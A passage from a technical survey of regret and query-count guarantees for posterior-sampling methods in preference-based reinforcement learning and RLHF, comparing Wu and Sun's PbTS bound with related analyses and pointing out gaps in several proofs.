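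The eluder dimension can also be much larger than the logarithm of the number of functions. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 responses has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. There are 1,000 possible reward functions, and the logarithm of 1,000 is about 7. But comparing two bad responses reveals nothing about which of the others is good, and the eluder dimension is close to 1,000. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of complexity in supervised learning, is only 1 for this class. Russo and Van Roy argue that such measures are not enough to analyse posterior sampling.

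Wu and Sun use the eluder dimension to count the rounds in which the largest disagreement exceeds $\omega$. They first need to convert predicted probabilities into rewards. Because the link function has slope at least $1/\kappa$, two reward functions whose predictions differ by $q$ assign reward differences that are at most $\kappa q$ apart. Every member of the version space is therefore within a total squared distance of $\kappa^2 b$ from the estimate, measured in reward. The count then follows in three steps:

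1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the absolute disagreements between two members of the version space on all past pairs add up to at most $2\kappa\sqrt{Tb}$. If the two disagree by more than $\omega$ on a new pair, their disagreements must also add up to more than $\omega$ on every group of past pairs on which the new pair depends. There can be at most $2\kappa\sqrt{Tb}/\omega$ such groups without overlap.
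2. Let $d$ be the eluder dimension, and take any $m$ pairs in order. Sort them into groups so that each pair is independent of those already in its group. No group can hold more than $d$ pairs, so some pair eventually depends on at least $m/d - 1$ separate groups.
3. Applying both facts to the $m$ rounds with disagreement above $\omega$ gives $m \le d\,(2\kappa\sqrt{Tb}/\omega + 1)$.

The number of rounds with disagreement above $\omega$ is thus roughly proportional to $1/\omega$. Large disagreements are rare and frequent ones are small. Adding up over all sizes of disagreement contributes only a logarithm, and the lemma follows:

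$$\sum_{t\ \text{queried}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\big(r_t(\tau^0_t)-r_t(\tau^1_t)\big) - \big(r^*(\tau^0_t)-r^*(\tau^1_t)\big)\big|\Big] = O\big(\kappa\, d\,\sqrt{Tb}\,\log(HT)\big).$$

The sum covers only rounds with a query, since the other rounds add no answer to the version space.

### The regret bound

Applying the lemma to rewards and to transition rules gives Wu and Sun's main result for PbTS, Theorem 5.4:

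$$\text{BayesRegret}_T = \tilde O\Big(T\epsilon + H^2\,\dim_1(\mathcal{P})\sqrt{T\iota_P} + \kappa\,\dim_1(\tilde{\mathcal{R}})\sqrt{T\iota_R}\Big).$$

The notation $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. $\mathcal{P}$ is the class of transition rules and $\tilde{\mathcal{R}}$ the class of reward differences.

| Factor | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $T\epsilon$ | Cost of not asking, where $\epsilon$ is the threshold for a query | Each round without a query adds at most $\epsilon$ |
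| $H^2$ | Length of an episode | One $H$ from the simulation lemma, one from adding the errors of $H$ steps |
| $\dim_1(\mathcal{P})$, $\dim_1(\tilde{\mathcal{R}})$ | Eluder dimensions of the two classes at scale $1/T$ | Counting the rounds with large disagreement |
| $\iota_P$, $\iota_R$ | Logarithms of the two bracketing numbers | The sizes of the version spaces |
| $\kappa$ | Inverse of the link function's smallest slope | Converting errors in probability into errors in reward |

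For linear reward functions with $d$ features, $\dim_1(\tilde{\mathcal{R}})$ and $\iota_R$ are both about $d$, so the reward term is of order $\kappa d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$. When the learner observes linear rewards directly, Russo and Van Roy's bound for posterior sampling is of order $d\sqrt{T}\log T$, which is optimal up to the logarithm. Ignoring logarithms, the preference bound is larger by a factor of $\kappa\sqrt{d}$. The extra $\sqrt{d}$ appears because the eluder dimension is outside the square root.

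Wu and Sun also state a version with a related measure, the sequential extrapolation coefficient, inside the square root. That version depends on a companion lemma on squared disagreements, and the lemma's proof has a gap. The proof derives the lemma from the definition of the version space, which limits disagreement on past pairs but not on the next one. Theorem 5.4 doesn't use this lemma.

The bound depends on the function classes but not on how the prior spreads probability over them, so a well-informed prior gives no better guarantee than a vague one. *Lifting the Information Ratio* (2022) obtains a bound that is smaller when the prior is more informative, in a simpler setting called a contextual bandit. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner sees a context, such as a prompt, picks one of $K$ actions and observes a binary loss. The Bayesian regret of posterior sampling is at most of order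 $\sqrt{KTE}$, where $E$ is the entropy of the prior, a measure of its uncertainty. For 1,000 equally likely parameters, the entropy is about 6.9. If one parameter has probability 99% and the rest share the remainder equally, the entropy is about 0.13 and the bound is about seven times smaller.

### The exponential factor

With the logistic link, $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the episode length and is about 22,000 for ten-step episodes. If the eluder dimension of the reward differences and $\iota_R$ are both 10, the bound's reward term alone exceeds $2HT$, the largest possible regret, for the first 1.2 billion rounds, even without the hidden constants and logarithms.

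If trajectory rewards lie between 0 and 1 instead, $\kappa$ is about 5, and the same calculation gives about 6,500 rounds. But this range implies that the person would prefer the best possible trajectory to the worst only 73% of the time, which is implausible when one answer is clearly right and the other clearly wrong.

Part of the factor arises because the proof allows the same error at every winning probability. When the person almost always prefers one trajectory, the answers vary little, so the learner can estimate that probability very precisely. After $n$ answers about one pair whose rewards differ by 10, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $\sqrt{\kappa/n}$ when $n$ is much larger than $\kappa$. The proof's conversion gives $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 150 times larger.

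It is hard to tell two good responses apart by comparing each with a much worse one. Suppose three responses have rewards 0, 9 and 10. The response worth 9 beats the one worth 0 in 99.988% of comparisons, and the response worth 10 beats it in 99.995%. Detecting that difference takes tens of thousands of answers. Comparing the two good responses with each other takes far fewer, because the better one wins 73% of the time.

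*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to remove the exponential factor for a different algorithm, designed for language models. The algorithm works in stages, each with a fixed comparator policy. In each stage, the learner looks for a policy that beats the comparator nearly as often as the best policy would, and this policy becomes the next comparator. If the comparator is poor, the best policy beats it almost every time. The new policy must therefore beat it much more than half the time, so its reward is higher than the comparator's by at least a constant amount. The number of stages is the range of possible rewards, $R_{\max}$, rounded up. By the final stage, the comparator is good enough that comparisons with it avoid the flat part of the curve.

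The proof relies on a new conversion from probabilities to rewards. If a response's reward exceeds the comparator's by at most 1, the gap between its reward and the best response's is at most $20R_{\max}$ times the gap between their probabilities of beating the comparator.

Chen and colleagues show that the number of samples needed to come within $\epsilon'$ of the best reward grows like $R_{\max}^7/\epsilon'^2$. A regret of $\kappa\sqrt{T}$ corresponds to $\kappa^2/\epsilon'^2$ rounds. When the reward range is 10, $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million and $\kappa^2$ is about 490 million. These figures leave out everything else in the two bounds, including constants, but the gap widens quickly as the range grows. Chen and colleagues' result holds for a fixed true reward and uses no posterior. Their main theorem assumes that preference probabilities are linear in known features, and they extend it to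 more general classes in an appendix.

In an experiment on an eight-billion-parameter language model, Chen and colleagues also tested the choice of comparator separately. They trained the model repeatedly on new preferences between its own responses, using a trained reward model rather than people to supply the preferences. In one version, the second response of each pair came from the initial model instead. After three iterations, the two versions beat the initial model 91% and 89% of the time. Between the second and third iterations, the distribution of rewards hardly changed in the version that used the initial model's responses, but it clearly moved in the other. This fits the explanation that a weak comparator soon stops providing useful information.

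PbTS already compares each policy with its predecessor, so its comparators should generally improve too. However, a posterior draw can produce a poor policy in any round, and that policy becomes the next round's comparator. Wu and Sun's proof does not use the improvement, because it takes the smallest slope over the whole range of possible differences.

Posterior sampling has better bounds in logistic bandits, where the learner picks one action and observes success or failure, and the probability of success is a logistic function of the action's hidden score. *Lifting the Information Ratio* gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KdT}$ for $K$ actions and $d$ parameters, with no dependence on $\kappa$. However, $K$ would be enormous if every trajectory counted as an action. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) gives a bound that does not depend on $K$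 and grows only logarithmically with the steepness of the logistic curve.

Dong, Ma and Van Roy (2019), in *On the Performance of Thompson Sampling on Logistic Bandits*, claimed a bound that does not depend on the steepness. According to *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits*, their regret analysis is incorrect because it applies an earlier theorem to a different quantity than the theorem requires.

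None of these bandit results removes $\kappa$ from the bound for PbTS, because they measure regret differently. Regret in a logistic bandit is the loss in probability of success, while regret in preference-based learning is the loss in hidden reward. The bandit proofs therefore don't need to convert probabilities back into rewards, the step that introduces $\kappa$ in Wu and Sun's proof.

### When the learner asks

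After running its two policies, PbTS decides whether to query the person. It considers two fresh draws $r$ and $r'$ from the posterior and computes their expected disagreement about the pair of trajectories. It makes a query only if

$$\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\Big[\big|\big(r(\tau^0_t)-r(\tau^1_t)\big)-\big(r'(\tau^0_t)-r'(\tau^1_t)\big)\big|\Big] > \epsilon.$$

The rule averages over possible draws, so a single unusual pair does not trigger a query. The learner can estimate this average by sampling many pairs of reward functions.

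In the normal example, the learner permanently stops asking about the pair after 31 queries with a threshold of 0.2, and after 127 with a threshold of 0.1. Halving the threshold takes about four times as many queries because the disagreement shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of observations.

Wu and Sun extend this to general classes in a second lemma (C.6). If the average disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$, then either the version space contains two functions that disagree by more than $\epsilon/2$, or draws from outside the set contribute more than $\epsilon/2$ to the average. The second case is rare. The counting argument above limits the first, and gives

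$$\text{BayesQueries}_T = \tilde O\left(\min\left\{\frac{\kappa\sqrt{T\iota_R}}{\epsilon}\dim_1(\tilde{\mathcal{R}}),\ \frac{\kappa^2\iota_R}{\epsilon^2}\dim_2(\tilde{\mathcal{R}})\right\}\right),$$

with both dimensions at scale $\epsilon/2$.

The eluder dimension $\dim_2$ is defined with squared disagreements and is never smaller than $\dim_1$. With three responses A, B and C, two reward functions can disagree by $0.7\omega$ on the pair A and B and by $0.7\omega$ on the pair B and C. The squares add up to $0.98\omega^2$, within the limit of $\omega^2$, but the functions can disagree by $1.4\omega$ on A and C. The third pair is then independent of the other two, and the dimension can be 3 instead of 2. The second bound on queries uses this larger dimension but has no factor of $\sqrt{T}$.

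A smaller threshold reduces regret but requires more queries. With $\epsilon = T^{-\beta}$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1/2, regret is of order $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{2\beta}$, ignoring every factor except $T$. The first term of the regret bound, $T\epsilon$, relies on an independence condition that a later section examines. For a million rounds, the orders of magnitude are:

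| $\beta$ | Threshold $\epsilon$ | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.032 | 32,000 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1/2 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The omitted factors are large. For ten-step episodes with the logistic link, the $\kappa^2$ in the query bound is about 490 million, so the theorem does not guarantee any saving in queries until the learner has run for at least roughly that many rounds.

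Wu and Sun call the trade-off optimal in $T$ because of a lower bound in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023). The bound applies to contextual dueling bandits, a special case of comparing trajectories in which the learner sees a context and compares two actions. Every algorithm has regret of order at least $\sqrt{T}$ on some instance of this problem. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order $T^{1-\beta}$ on every instance, then the number of queries it makes on some instance is at least of order $T^{2\beta}$.

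This lower bound concerns worst-case regret, whereas the guarantee for PbTS is Bayesian. Under a particular prior, the hard instances may be so improbable that a learner can beat the trade-off on average. But the theorem for PbTS covers every prior on the class, including priors concentrated on hard instances, so improving the exponents for all priors at once is probably impossible.

Much better results are possible on easy instances, where the person prefers the best action by a wide margin. Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm, AURORA, has regret of order $\min\{\sqrt{T}, d/\Delta\}$ and makes at most of order $\min\{T, d^2/\Delta^2\}$ queries, where $d$ is the eluder dimension and $\Delta$ is the smallest margin by which the person prefers the best action to any other. With $d = 10$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, the regret is of order 100 and the number of queries is at most of order 10,000, however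 long the learner runs. AURORA doesn't need to know $\Delta$ in advance.

AURORA queries only when more than one action could still be the best, whereas PbTS can query even after it has settled on the best policy. If transitions are random, running the same policy twice can produce two different trajectories, and PbTS may query because it is unsure how much their rewards differ, even though the answer would not change its policy. AURORA avoids these queries, but it has to maintain a version space and find every action that is optimal for some function in it, while PbTS needs only samples from the posterior.

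## Other Bayesian analyses of preference learning

Wu and Sun's proof is one of several that treat the true reward as a draw from a prior. The others differ from it in their measure of progress, their goal or the kind of function they sample. For ordinary posterior sampling, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* divides earlier Bayesian analyses into concentration arguments and information-theoretic ones. Concentration arguments, like Wu and Sun's, build a set that very probably contains the truth. Information-theoretic arguments measure how much the learner finds out about the best policy. The oldest regret bound for preference-based reinforcement learning is information-theoretic.

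### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues proved that bound for Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS) in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019). In each round, DPS draws two models independently from the posterior, each consisting of a reward function and a transition rule. It computes the optimal policy for each model and runs each policy for one episode, and the person then says which trajectory is better. PbTS draws only one model per round and compares the resulting policy with the previous one. *Duel-Evolve* (2026) describes a similar two-draw rule for choosing among answers written by a language model, with a language model as the judge.

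DPS represents a trajectory by a vector $x$ that counts its visits to each of the $SA$ combinations of state and action. The theorem assumes a linear link function:

$$\Pr(\tau^0 \text{ preferred to } \tau^1) = \tfrac12 + r^*(\tau^0) - r^*(\tau^1).$$

A reward difference of 0.1 gives a 60% preference, and a difference of 0.2 gives 70%. This requires scaling rewards so that no two trajectories differ by more than 0.5. The slope is 1 everywhere, so the factor $\kappa$ disappears. If the learner records each answer as $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, the average answer equals the reward difference, so the learner can estimate the rewards by linear regression.

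The proof rests on the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy introduced for ordinary bandits. For the policy $\pi^0_t$, it is

$$\Gamma_t = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[V^* - V(\pi^0_t) \mid \mathcal{H}_t]\big)^2}{I_t}.$$

The denominator $I_t$ is the mutual information between the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the round's observations, which is the average reduction in the entropy of the posterior on $\pi^*$ from that round. Novoseller and colleagues write the numerator as the average answer if $\pi^0_t$ were optimal minus the average answer for the actual $\pi^0_t$. With a linear link, this difference equals the regret because the comparator's reward cancels.

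In a variant of the earlier example with options A and B, the better option is worth 0.25 and the other 0. The posterior gives A a 70% chance of being better, and the comparator plays A. Posterior sampling has an expected regret of 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.105 and gains about 0.033 nats of information, so the ratio is 0.105²/0.033, or about 0.33. A learner that always compares A with A has a lower expected regret, 0.075, but gains no information, so its ratio is infinite.

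A limit on the ratio gives a limit on regret. The learner can never gain more information about $\pi^*$ than the entropy of $\pi^*$ under the prior, written $\mathrm{Ent}(\pi^*)$. If $\Gamma_t \le \bar\Gamma$ in every round, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives, over $n$ rounds,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\big[V^* - V(\pi^0_t)\big] \le \sum_{t=1}^{n}\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,\mathbb{E}[I_t]} \le \sqrt{\bar\Gamma\, n\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi^*)}.$$

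There are at most $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies, so the entropy is at most $SH\log A$. For DPS with a known transition rule, the ratio is at most $SA/2$. The factor $1/2$ comes from Pinsker's inequality, which implies that shifting the average answer by $\Delta$ takes at least $2\Delta^2$ of information. The factor $SA$ comes from the number of unknown rewards. The average answer is linear in these rewards, so evidence about one policy also bears on others.

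The full proof has three steps:

1. DPS is consistent, meaning that the probability of drawing the optimal policy tends to 1. If the learner stopped visiting some combination of state and action, its reward would remain uncertain, and the learner would eventually draw a value high enough to make it return.
2. If the comparator's distribution never changes, the ratio has a limit of at most $SA/2$ as the estimated transition rule converges.
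3. The comparator's distribution does change, but by step 1 it converges, and the mutual information converges with it. The limit on the ratio therefore still applies eventually.

Theorem 3 gives an asymptotic rate of $S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$ for the expected Bayesian regret of DPS, with probability $1-\delta$, where $T$ counts time steps rather than rounds. Osband and colleagues' bound for numerical rewards has an extra factor of $H$, but it uses a different reward scale. The DPS rate also gains a factor of $2H$ if trajectory rewards lie between 0 and $H$ instead of within 0.5 of each other.

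The result isn't finite-time because it relies on two kinds of convergence and gives no rate for either. Novoseller and colleagues note that step 2 holds at every round if the learner already knows the transition rule. In that case step 3 also seems unnecessary, if the draws come from the exact posterior. The information ratio conditions on the history, which fixes the comparator's distribution for that round even if the distribution changes later. The bound of $SA/2$ then applies in every round, and the two policies' combined regret is at most $S\sqrt{2AHn\log A}$ after any number of rounds $n$.

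With six states, two actions and ten-step episodes, the bound is about $32\sqrt{n}$. Regret on this scale is at most $n$, so the bound becomes informative after about 1,000 rounds, compared with 1.2 billion for PbTS with the logistic link. Much of the difference comes from the linear link, which makes answers equally informative at every reward difference. This is hard to believe when people compare a very good trajectory with a very bad one.

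### Why linear-bandit proofs did not carry over

In a linear bandit, the learner picks an action with feature vector $x$ and observes its noisy reward. The uncertainty about that reward is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top M^{-1}x}$, where $M$ is $\lambda I$ plus the sum of $xx^\top$ over past observations. Each action that causes regret also enlarges $M$, so no action's reward can stay uncertain for long, and the total uncertainty over $T$ rounds grows only like $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

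With preference feedback, the regret depends on the vectors $x^0$ and $x^1$ of the two trajectories, but $M$ grows only through their difference. All trajectories have $H$ steps, so the entries of $x^0 - x^1$ always sum to zero, and the learner never gets data on a constant added to every reward. Along that direction $M$ keeps its initial value, so $\sqrt{x^\top M^{-1}x}$ is at least $H/\sqrt{SA\lambda}$ for every trajectory. A bound that sums these uncertainties therefore grows linearly in $T$, which is why Novoseller and colleagues turned to the information ratio. Wu and Sun's later decomposition avoids the problem by subtracting the comparator before bounding the regret, so that only differences remain.

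The same constant causes a problem in step 1. One proposition there states that the sampled rewards converge to the true rewards, and its proof sketch is meant to show that every eigenvalue of the sampling covariance tends to zero, but the eigenvalue for the constant can't. The problem is probably limited, because the constant doesn't affect which policy is optimal. The proof needs the reward differences to converge.

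The regret argument, which is based on the information ratio, also requires the learner to draw each policy with exactly its posterior probability of being optimal. But DPS draws rewards from a normal distribution, although the answers take only two values, and it widens that distribution by a growing factor borrowed from linear-bandit theory. The consistency argument uses this widened distribution rather than the exact posterior.

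### Choosing policies for the information they bring

Posterior sampling explores only because its draws vary. Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, have the learner seek information deliberately. It picks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[V(\pi) \mid \mathcal{H}_t] + w\, I_t^{\pi},$$

where $I_t^{\pi}$ is the information that running $\pi$ would bring about a chosen learning target and $w$ is an adjustable weight. In a small problem, the target can be the whole environment. In a large one, Qi and colleagues use a surrogate environment, a simplified version that records only which of a finite number of groups the true environment belongs to. This matters because identifying one environment exactly among infinitely many can take an unlimited amount of information, whereas identifying one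 of $K(\epsilon)$ groups takes at most $\log K(\epsilon)$.

Qi and colleagues' Bayesian regret bound is of order $H^{3/2}\sqrt{T\log K(\epsilon)}$, or $H^2\sqrt{SAT}$ when the states and actions fit in a table. They call a comparison with Wu and Sun's bound coarse because the two bounds depend on different measures of complexity, but they judge their own to be better in the tabular case.

The bound has no factor of $\kappa$, even though the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. One reason for caution is that $I_t^{\pi}$ counts the information in the numerical rewards along both trajectories, which the learner never sees. Hypotheses B and C differ by one point on every trajectory, so seeing a reward would help to tell them apart, but seeing a preference would not. $I_t^{\pi}$ therefore stays positive in every round, and the total of these terms can grow without limit, whereas the usual argument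 works only if the total stays below the entropy of the target. Qi and colleagues also use results on posterior consistency, but the posterior cannot become consistent about a constant that the learner cannot infer from preferences. A safer objective would count only the information in the trajectories and the answer.

### Learning a final policy from an imperfect rater

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, evaluate only the policy the learner outputs after $K$ rounds. They measure simple regret, the gap between $V^*$ and that policy's value. Their algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), updates its prior using $N$ recorded comparisons, then draws two models per round, as DPS does.

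The comparisons come from a rater whose competence is described by two parameters, $\lambda$ and $\beta$. The true reward of a trajectory is $\langle\phi(\tau),\theta\rangle$, where $\phi(\tau)$ is a known feature vector and $\theta$ is unknown. The rater doesn't know $\theta$ either, and judges by an estimate $\vartheta$ drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\theta$ and variance $1/\lambda^2$ in each coordinate, so a large $\lambda$ means a well-informed rater. The probability that the rater prefers one trajectory to another is the logistic function of $\beta$ times the difference in their estimated rewards, so $\beta$ determines how consistently the rater follows the estimate. For an estimated difference of 1, the rater picks the trajectory with the higher estimated reward 62% of the time if $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% of the time if $\beta = 5$.

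Both parts enter the posterior through the likelihood. With $\nu_0$ as the prior on $\theta$, the model implies

$$\Pr(\theta \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; \nu_0(\theta)\int \mathcal{N}(\vartheta;\theta, I/\lambda^2)\prod_i \Phi\big(\beta\langle\phi(\tau_i^+)-\phi(\tau_i^-),\vartheta\rangle\big)\,d\vartheta.$$

A small $\beta$ flattens each factor in the product, so each answer moves the posterior less. A small $\lambda$ weakens the link between what the rater believes and what is true. Collecting more answers can make up for a small $\beta$ but not for a small $\lambda$, because all the answers depend on the same mistaken estimate.

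Agnihotri and colleagues' formula for the posterior instead multiplies the probabilities of the answers given $\theta$, as though the rater formed a new estimate for each question. Their practical version of PSPL handles this correctly by estimating $\theta$ and $\vartheta$ together, with a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\lVert\theta-\vartheta\rVert^2$ for the distance between them. Both versions require values for $\beta$ and $\lambda$, and simulations in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) show that performance declines as the assumed values become less accurate.

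Theorem 4.4 states that, with probability at least $1-3\delta_1$, the simple regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{20\,\delta_2\,S^2AH^3\ln(2KSA/\delta_1)}{2K\big(1+\ln(SAH/\delta_1)\big)-\ln(SAH/\delta_1)}},$$

which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$. The quantity $\delta_2$ bounds the probability that the recorded comparisons point to the wrong policy. It falls exponentially with $N$.

The proof takes the square root of the product of two quantities. The first is the probability that the final draw leads to a suboptimal policy, and the second is the average squared difference between the final policy's value under the drawn model and its true value. More data never raise the first quantity on average, so $\delta_2$ also bounds it after the online rounds. If a policy has posterior probability $p$ of being optimal, posterior sampling chooses it wrongly with probability $p(1-p)$. This function is concave,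 so its average cannot rise as the posterior is updated.

This value difference comes from errors in both the drawn rewards and the drawn transition rule. The proof bounds it by the transition errors alone and drops the reward errors without explanation. This omission is serious because, when the transition rule is known, as for a language model answering one prompt, the argument would give zero regret before the rater had answered any questions.

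The theorem also cannot hold for a rater with limited knowledge. Suppose there are two options whose rewards have independent standard normal priors, and $\lambda = 1$. With unlimited answers, the learner finds out which option the rater thinks is better, but the rater is wrong 25% of the time. The learner has no other evidence, so its average simple regret stays at about 0.17 however large $N$ and $K$ become, whereas the theorem's bound tends to zero.

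A sign error hides the effect of $\lambda$. The proof bounds the probability that the rater prefers the worse trajectory by

$$\gamma = \exp\!\big(-\beta B\sqrt{2\ln(2\sqrt{d}N)}/\lambda - \beta\Delta_{\min}\big) + 1/N,$$

where $B$ limits the size of the features, $d$ is their number and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest true reward difference in the recorded data. The term with $\lambda$ represents the rater's ignorance, so it should raise the probability of error, but its minus sign lowers it. With $\beta = 10$, $B = 1$, $d = 12$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $\Delta_{\min} = 0.1$, the formula gives 16% for a rater with $\lambda = 50$ and 0.1% for a much less informed one with $\lambda = 5$. With the sign corrected, the bound for the less informed rater exceeds 1 and provides no guarantee.

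The remaining mismatch is easier to fix. PSPL outputs the policy that is optimal for the most probable parameters, but the proof is about the policy that is optimal for parameters drawn from the posterior. The learner could output that policy instead, as the practical version does. As it stands, the theorem at best describes the regret from not knowing the transition rule.

### Sampling action-value functions

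*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) keeps PbTS's comparator, but the learner draws an action-value function $f$ instead of a reward function and a transition rule. Here $f_h(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect from step $h$ onwards if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. Finding the best policy for a draw is simple when there are few actions, since the learner takes the action with the highest value in each state.

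Preferences depend on rewards, so the learner has to recover the reward implied by $f$ before it can compute the posterior:

$$r_f(s,a) = f_h(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} f_{h+1}(s',a')\big].$$

Computing the expectation over the next state $s'$ requires the transition rule. Feng and Fu call the algorithm model-free, but their main analysis assumes that this rule is known. In practice, they suggest estimating it from visit counts.

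Their Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret after every number of rounds $t$ up to $T$ satisfies

$$\text{Regret}(t) = O\big(H\sqrt{d\,t\,\beta_{\mathcal G}}\big), \qquad \beta_{\mathcal G} = 98\kappa^2\log(2HN/\delta).$$

Here $N$ is the bracketing number and $d$ is the Bellman eluder dimension, an eluder dimension for Bellman errors. The Bellman error of $f$ at a state and action is $f_h(s,a)$ minus the sum of the true immediate reward and the expected value of $f$ at the next step. Theorem 4.2 gives a similar bound for expected regret.

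The theorems assume that the link function's slope is bounded away from zero and that the function class satisfies realizability and completeness. Realizability means that the class contains every action-value function that could be the true one. Completeness means that applying the Bellman equation to a function in the class gives another function in the class. Both assumptions apply to an enlarged class $\mathcal{G}$ that also covers the possible posteriors. Feng and Fu note that $T$ answers have $2^T$ possible outcomes, so even a finite class can grow until the logarithm of its covering number is about $T\log 2$. The regret bound is then linear in $T$ and provides no useful guarantee.

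They also give $\kappa = 2$ for the logistic link, but the slope of the logistic function is at most 1/4, so $\kappa$ is at least 4. Over the range from $-H$ to $H$, $\kappa$ grows exponentially, as it does in Wu and Sun's bound.

### From an average to a high-probability bound

Feng and Fu's proof starts with the same substitution as Wu and Sun's, replacing $V^*$ with the sampled model's optimal value. The two values are equal on average, but that does not establish the bound in Feng and Fu's Theorem 4.1, which is meant to hold with probability $1-\delta$. In the two-option check of Wu and Sun's identity, the learner could incur a regret of 1 in a round whose reward error was 0, so a small total error in one run does not guarantee a small regret in that run.

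Martingale concentration, the standard way to turn a bound on expected regret into a high-probability bound, does not help either. It applies to sums whose terms each have mean zero given everything before them, because such terms tend to cancel. Here the same unknown $V^*$ appears in every round. If $V^*$ is higher than the posterior suggests, the substitution understates the regret in every round until the learner discovers this, and the errors add up.

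Markov's inequality turns a bound on expected regret into a high-probability bound, but the result grows as $1/\delta$, much faster than the theorem's $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}$. The difference matters when a rare reward function is very hard to learn. In the earlier example, where 1% of reward functions lead to a regret of 100,000, any bound that holds with probability 99.5% must be at least that large. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes the same limitation for posterior sampling with numerical rewards and points to modified algorithms that add optimism to obtain worst-case bounds. The substitution supports a bound on expected regret, as in Theorem 4.2, if the rest of the proof is sound.

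### Leaving out the comparator

After the substitution, Feng and Fu bound the difference between the current policy's value under the draw and its true value, without subtracting the comparator. They write this difference as a sum of Bellman errors. With a known transition rule, the Bellman error of $f$ is $r_f(s,a) - r^*(s,a)$, the error in the single-step reward. They then claim that the squared Bellman errors on past data sum to at most a multiple of $\beta_{\mathcal G}$, which would mean that preferences determine single-step rewards, including their level.

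The earlier example of two equally likely reward functions that always differ by 0.5 disproves the claim. In one-step episodes, the Bellman error has size 0.5 whenever the draw differs from the truth, so the sum of squared errors grows linearly with the number of rounds, while $\beta_{\mathcal G}$ grows only logarithmically. The learner has no regret in this example, so the theorem's conclusion still holds even though its proof fails.

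Feng and Fu's proof goes wrong when it reuses Wu and Sun's result on the disagreement between two posterior draws. That result requires feedback on each input whose probability depends on the function's value there. For Wu and Sun, the input is a pair of trajectories and the function gives their reward difference. Feng and Fu apply the result to single state-action pairs, which receive no feedback. They also treat the posterior draw as the maximum-likelihood estimate. In their simulation, the learned parameters settle at values different from the true ones while the policy becomes nearly optimal, as one would expect if preferences leave part of the reward undetermined.

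Restoring the comparator would repair this step. The sum of the Bellman errors along the current trajectory, minus the sum along the comparator's, equals the error in the reward difference, which the person's answers do constrain. But the proof would then have to count disagreements over pairs of trajectories, so the bound would depend on the eluder dimension of the reward differences, as Wu and Sun's does, rather than on the Bellman eluder dimension.

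## Guarantees that do not use a posterior on the true reward

Several algorithms have bounds on worst-case regret rather than Bayesian regret. Their proofs cannot replace the optimal value with the value of a posterior draw, because the true reward function is fixed and has no distribution for the draw to match. Most of these proofs instead rely on the learner overestimating the optimal value, either always or often enough. Another approach explores without a dedicated mechanism, because its objective keeps every policy somewhat random and ensures that small errors in the estimated reward cause little regret.

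### A reward function that posterior sampling neglects

Suppose that the prior is uniform on a million reward functions, one of which is the true reward. Option A is worth 0.5 under all of them. Option B is worth 1 under the true reward and 0 under the others, which differ from one another only in the rewards of further options that are all worse than A.

PbTS draws the exception about once in a million rounds. In the other rounds it plays A against A, and no answer to that comparison can change the posterior. It therefore takes about a million rounds on average to try B. Each of those rounds loses 0.5 on each of the two policies, so the expected regret is at least about a million. The Bayesian bound still holds because this reward function has a prior probability of one in a million, so those rounds add only 1 to the regret averaged over the prior.

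An optimistic learner would try B in the first round. With the logistic link, the person prefers B to A 62% of the time, and it takes about 110 comparisons on average to cancel odds of a million to one. The number of rounds needed to explore this problem well therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of reward functions, whereas with posterior sampling it grows in proportion to the number of reward functions.

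### Adding a bonus to the posterior

*Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) keeps the random draw but changes the distribution it comes from. The learner observes numerical rewards. Let $f(\theta,x,a)$ be the reward that parameter $\theta$ predicts for action $a$ in context $x$, and let $f(\theta,x)$ be the highest predicted reward in that context. After observing rewards $r_i$ for actions $a_i$, the learner draws $\theta$ with probability proportional to

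$$\text{prior}(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_i \Big[\eta\big(f(\theta,x_i,a_i)-r_i\big)^2 - \lambda\min\big(b,\,f(\theta,x_i)\big)\Big]\Big).$$

The squared error lowers the weight of parameters that fit the data badly. The term with $\lambda$ raises the weight of parameters that predict a high available reward in past contexts, up to a cap $b$. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary posterior sampling, which the paper describes as "not aggressive enough in selecting optimistic models".

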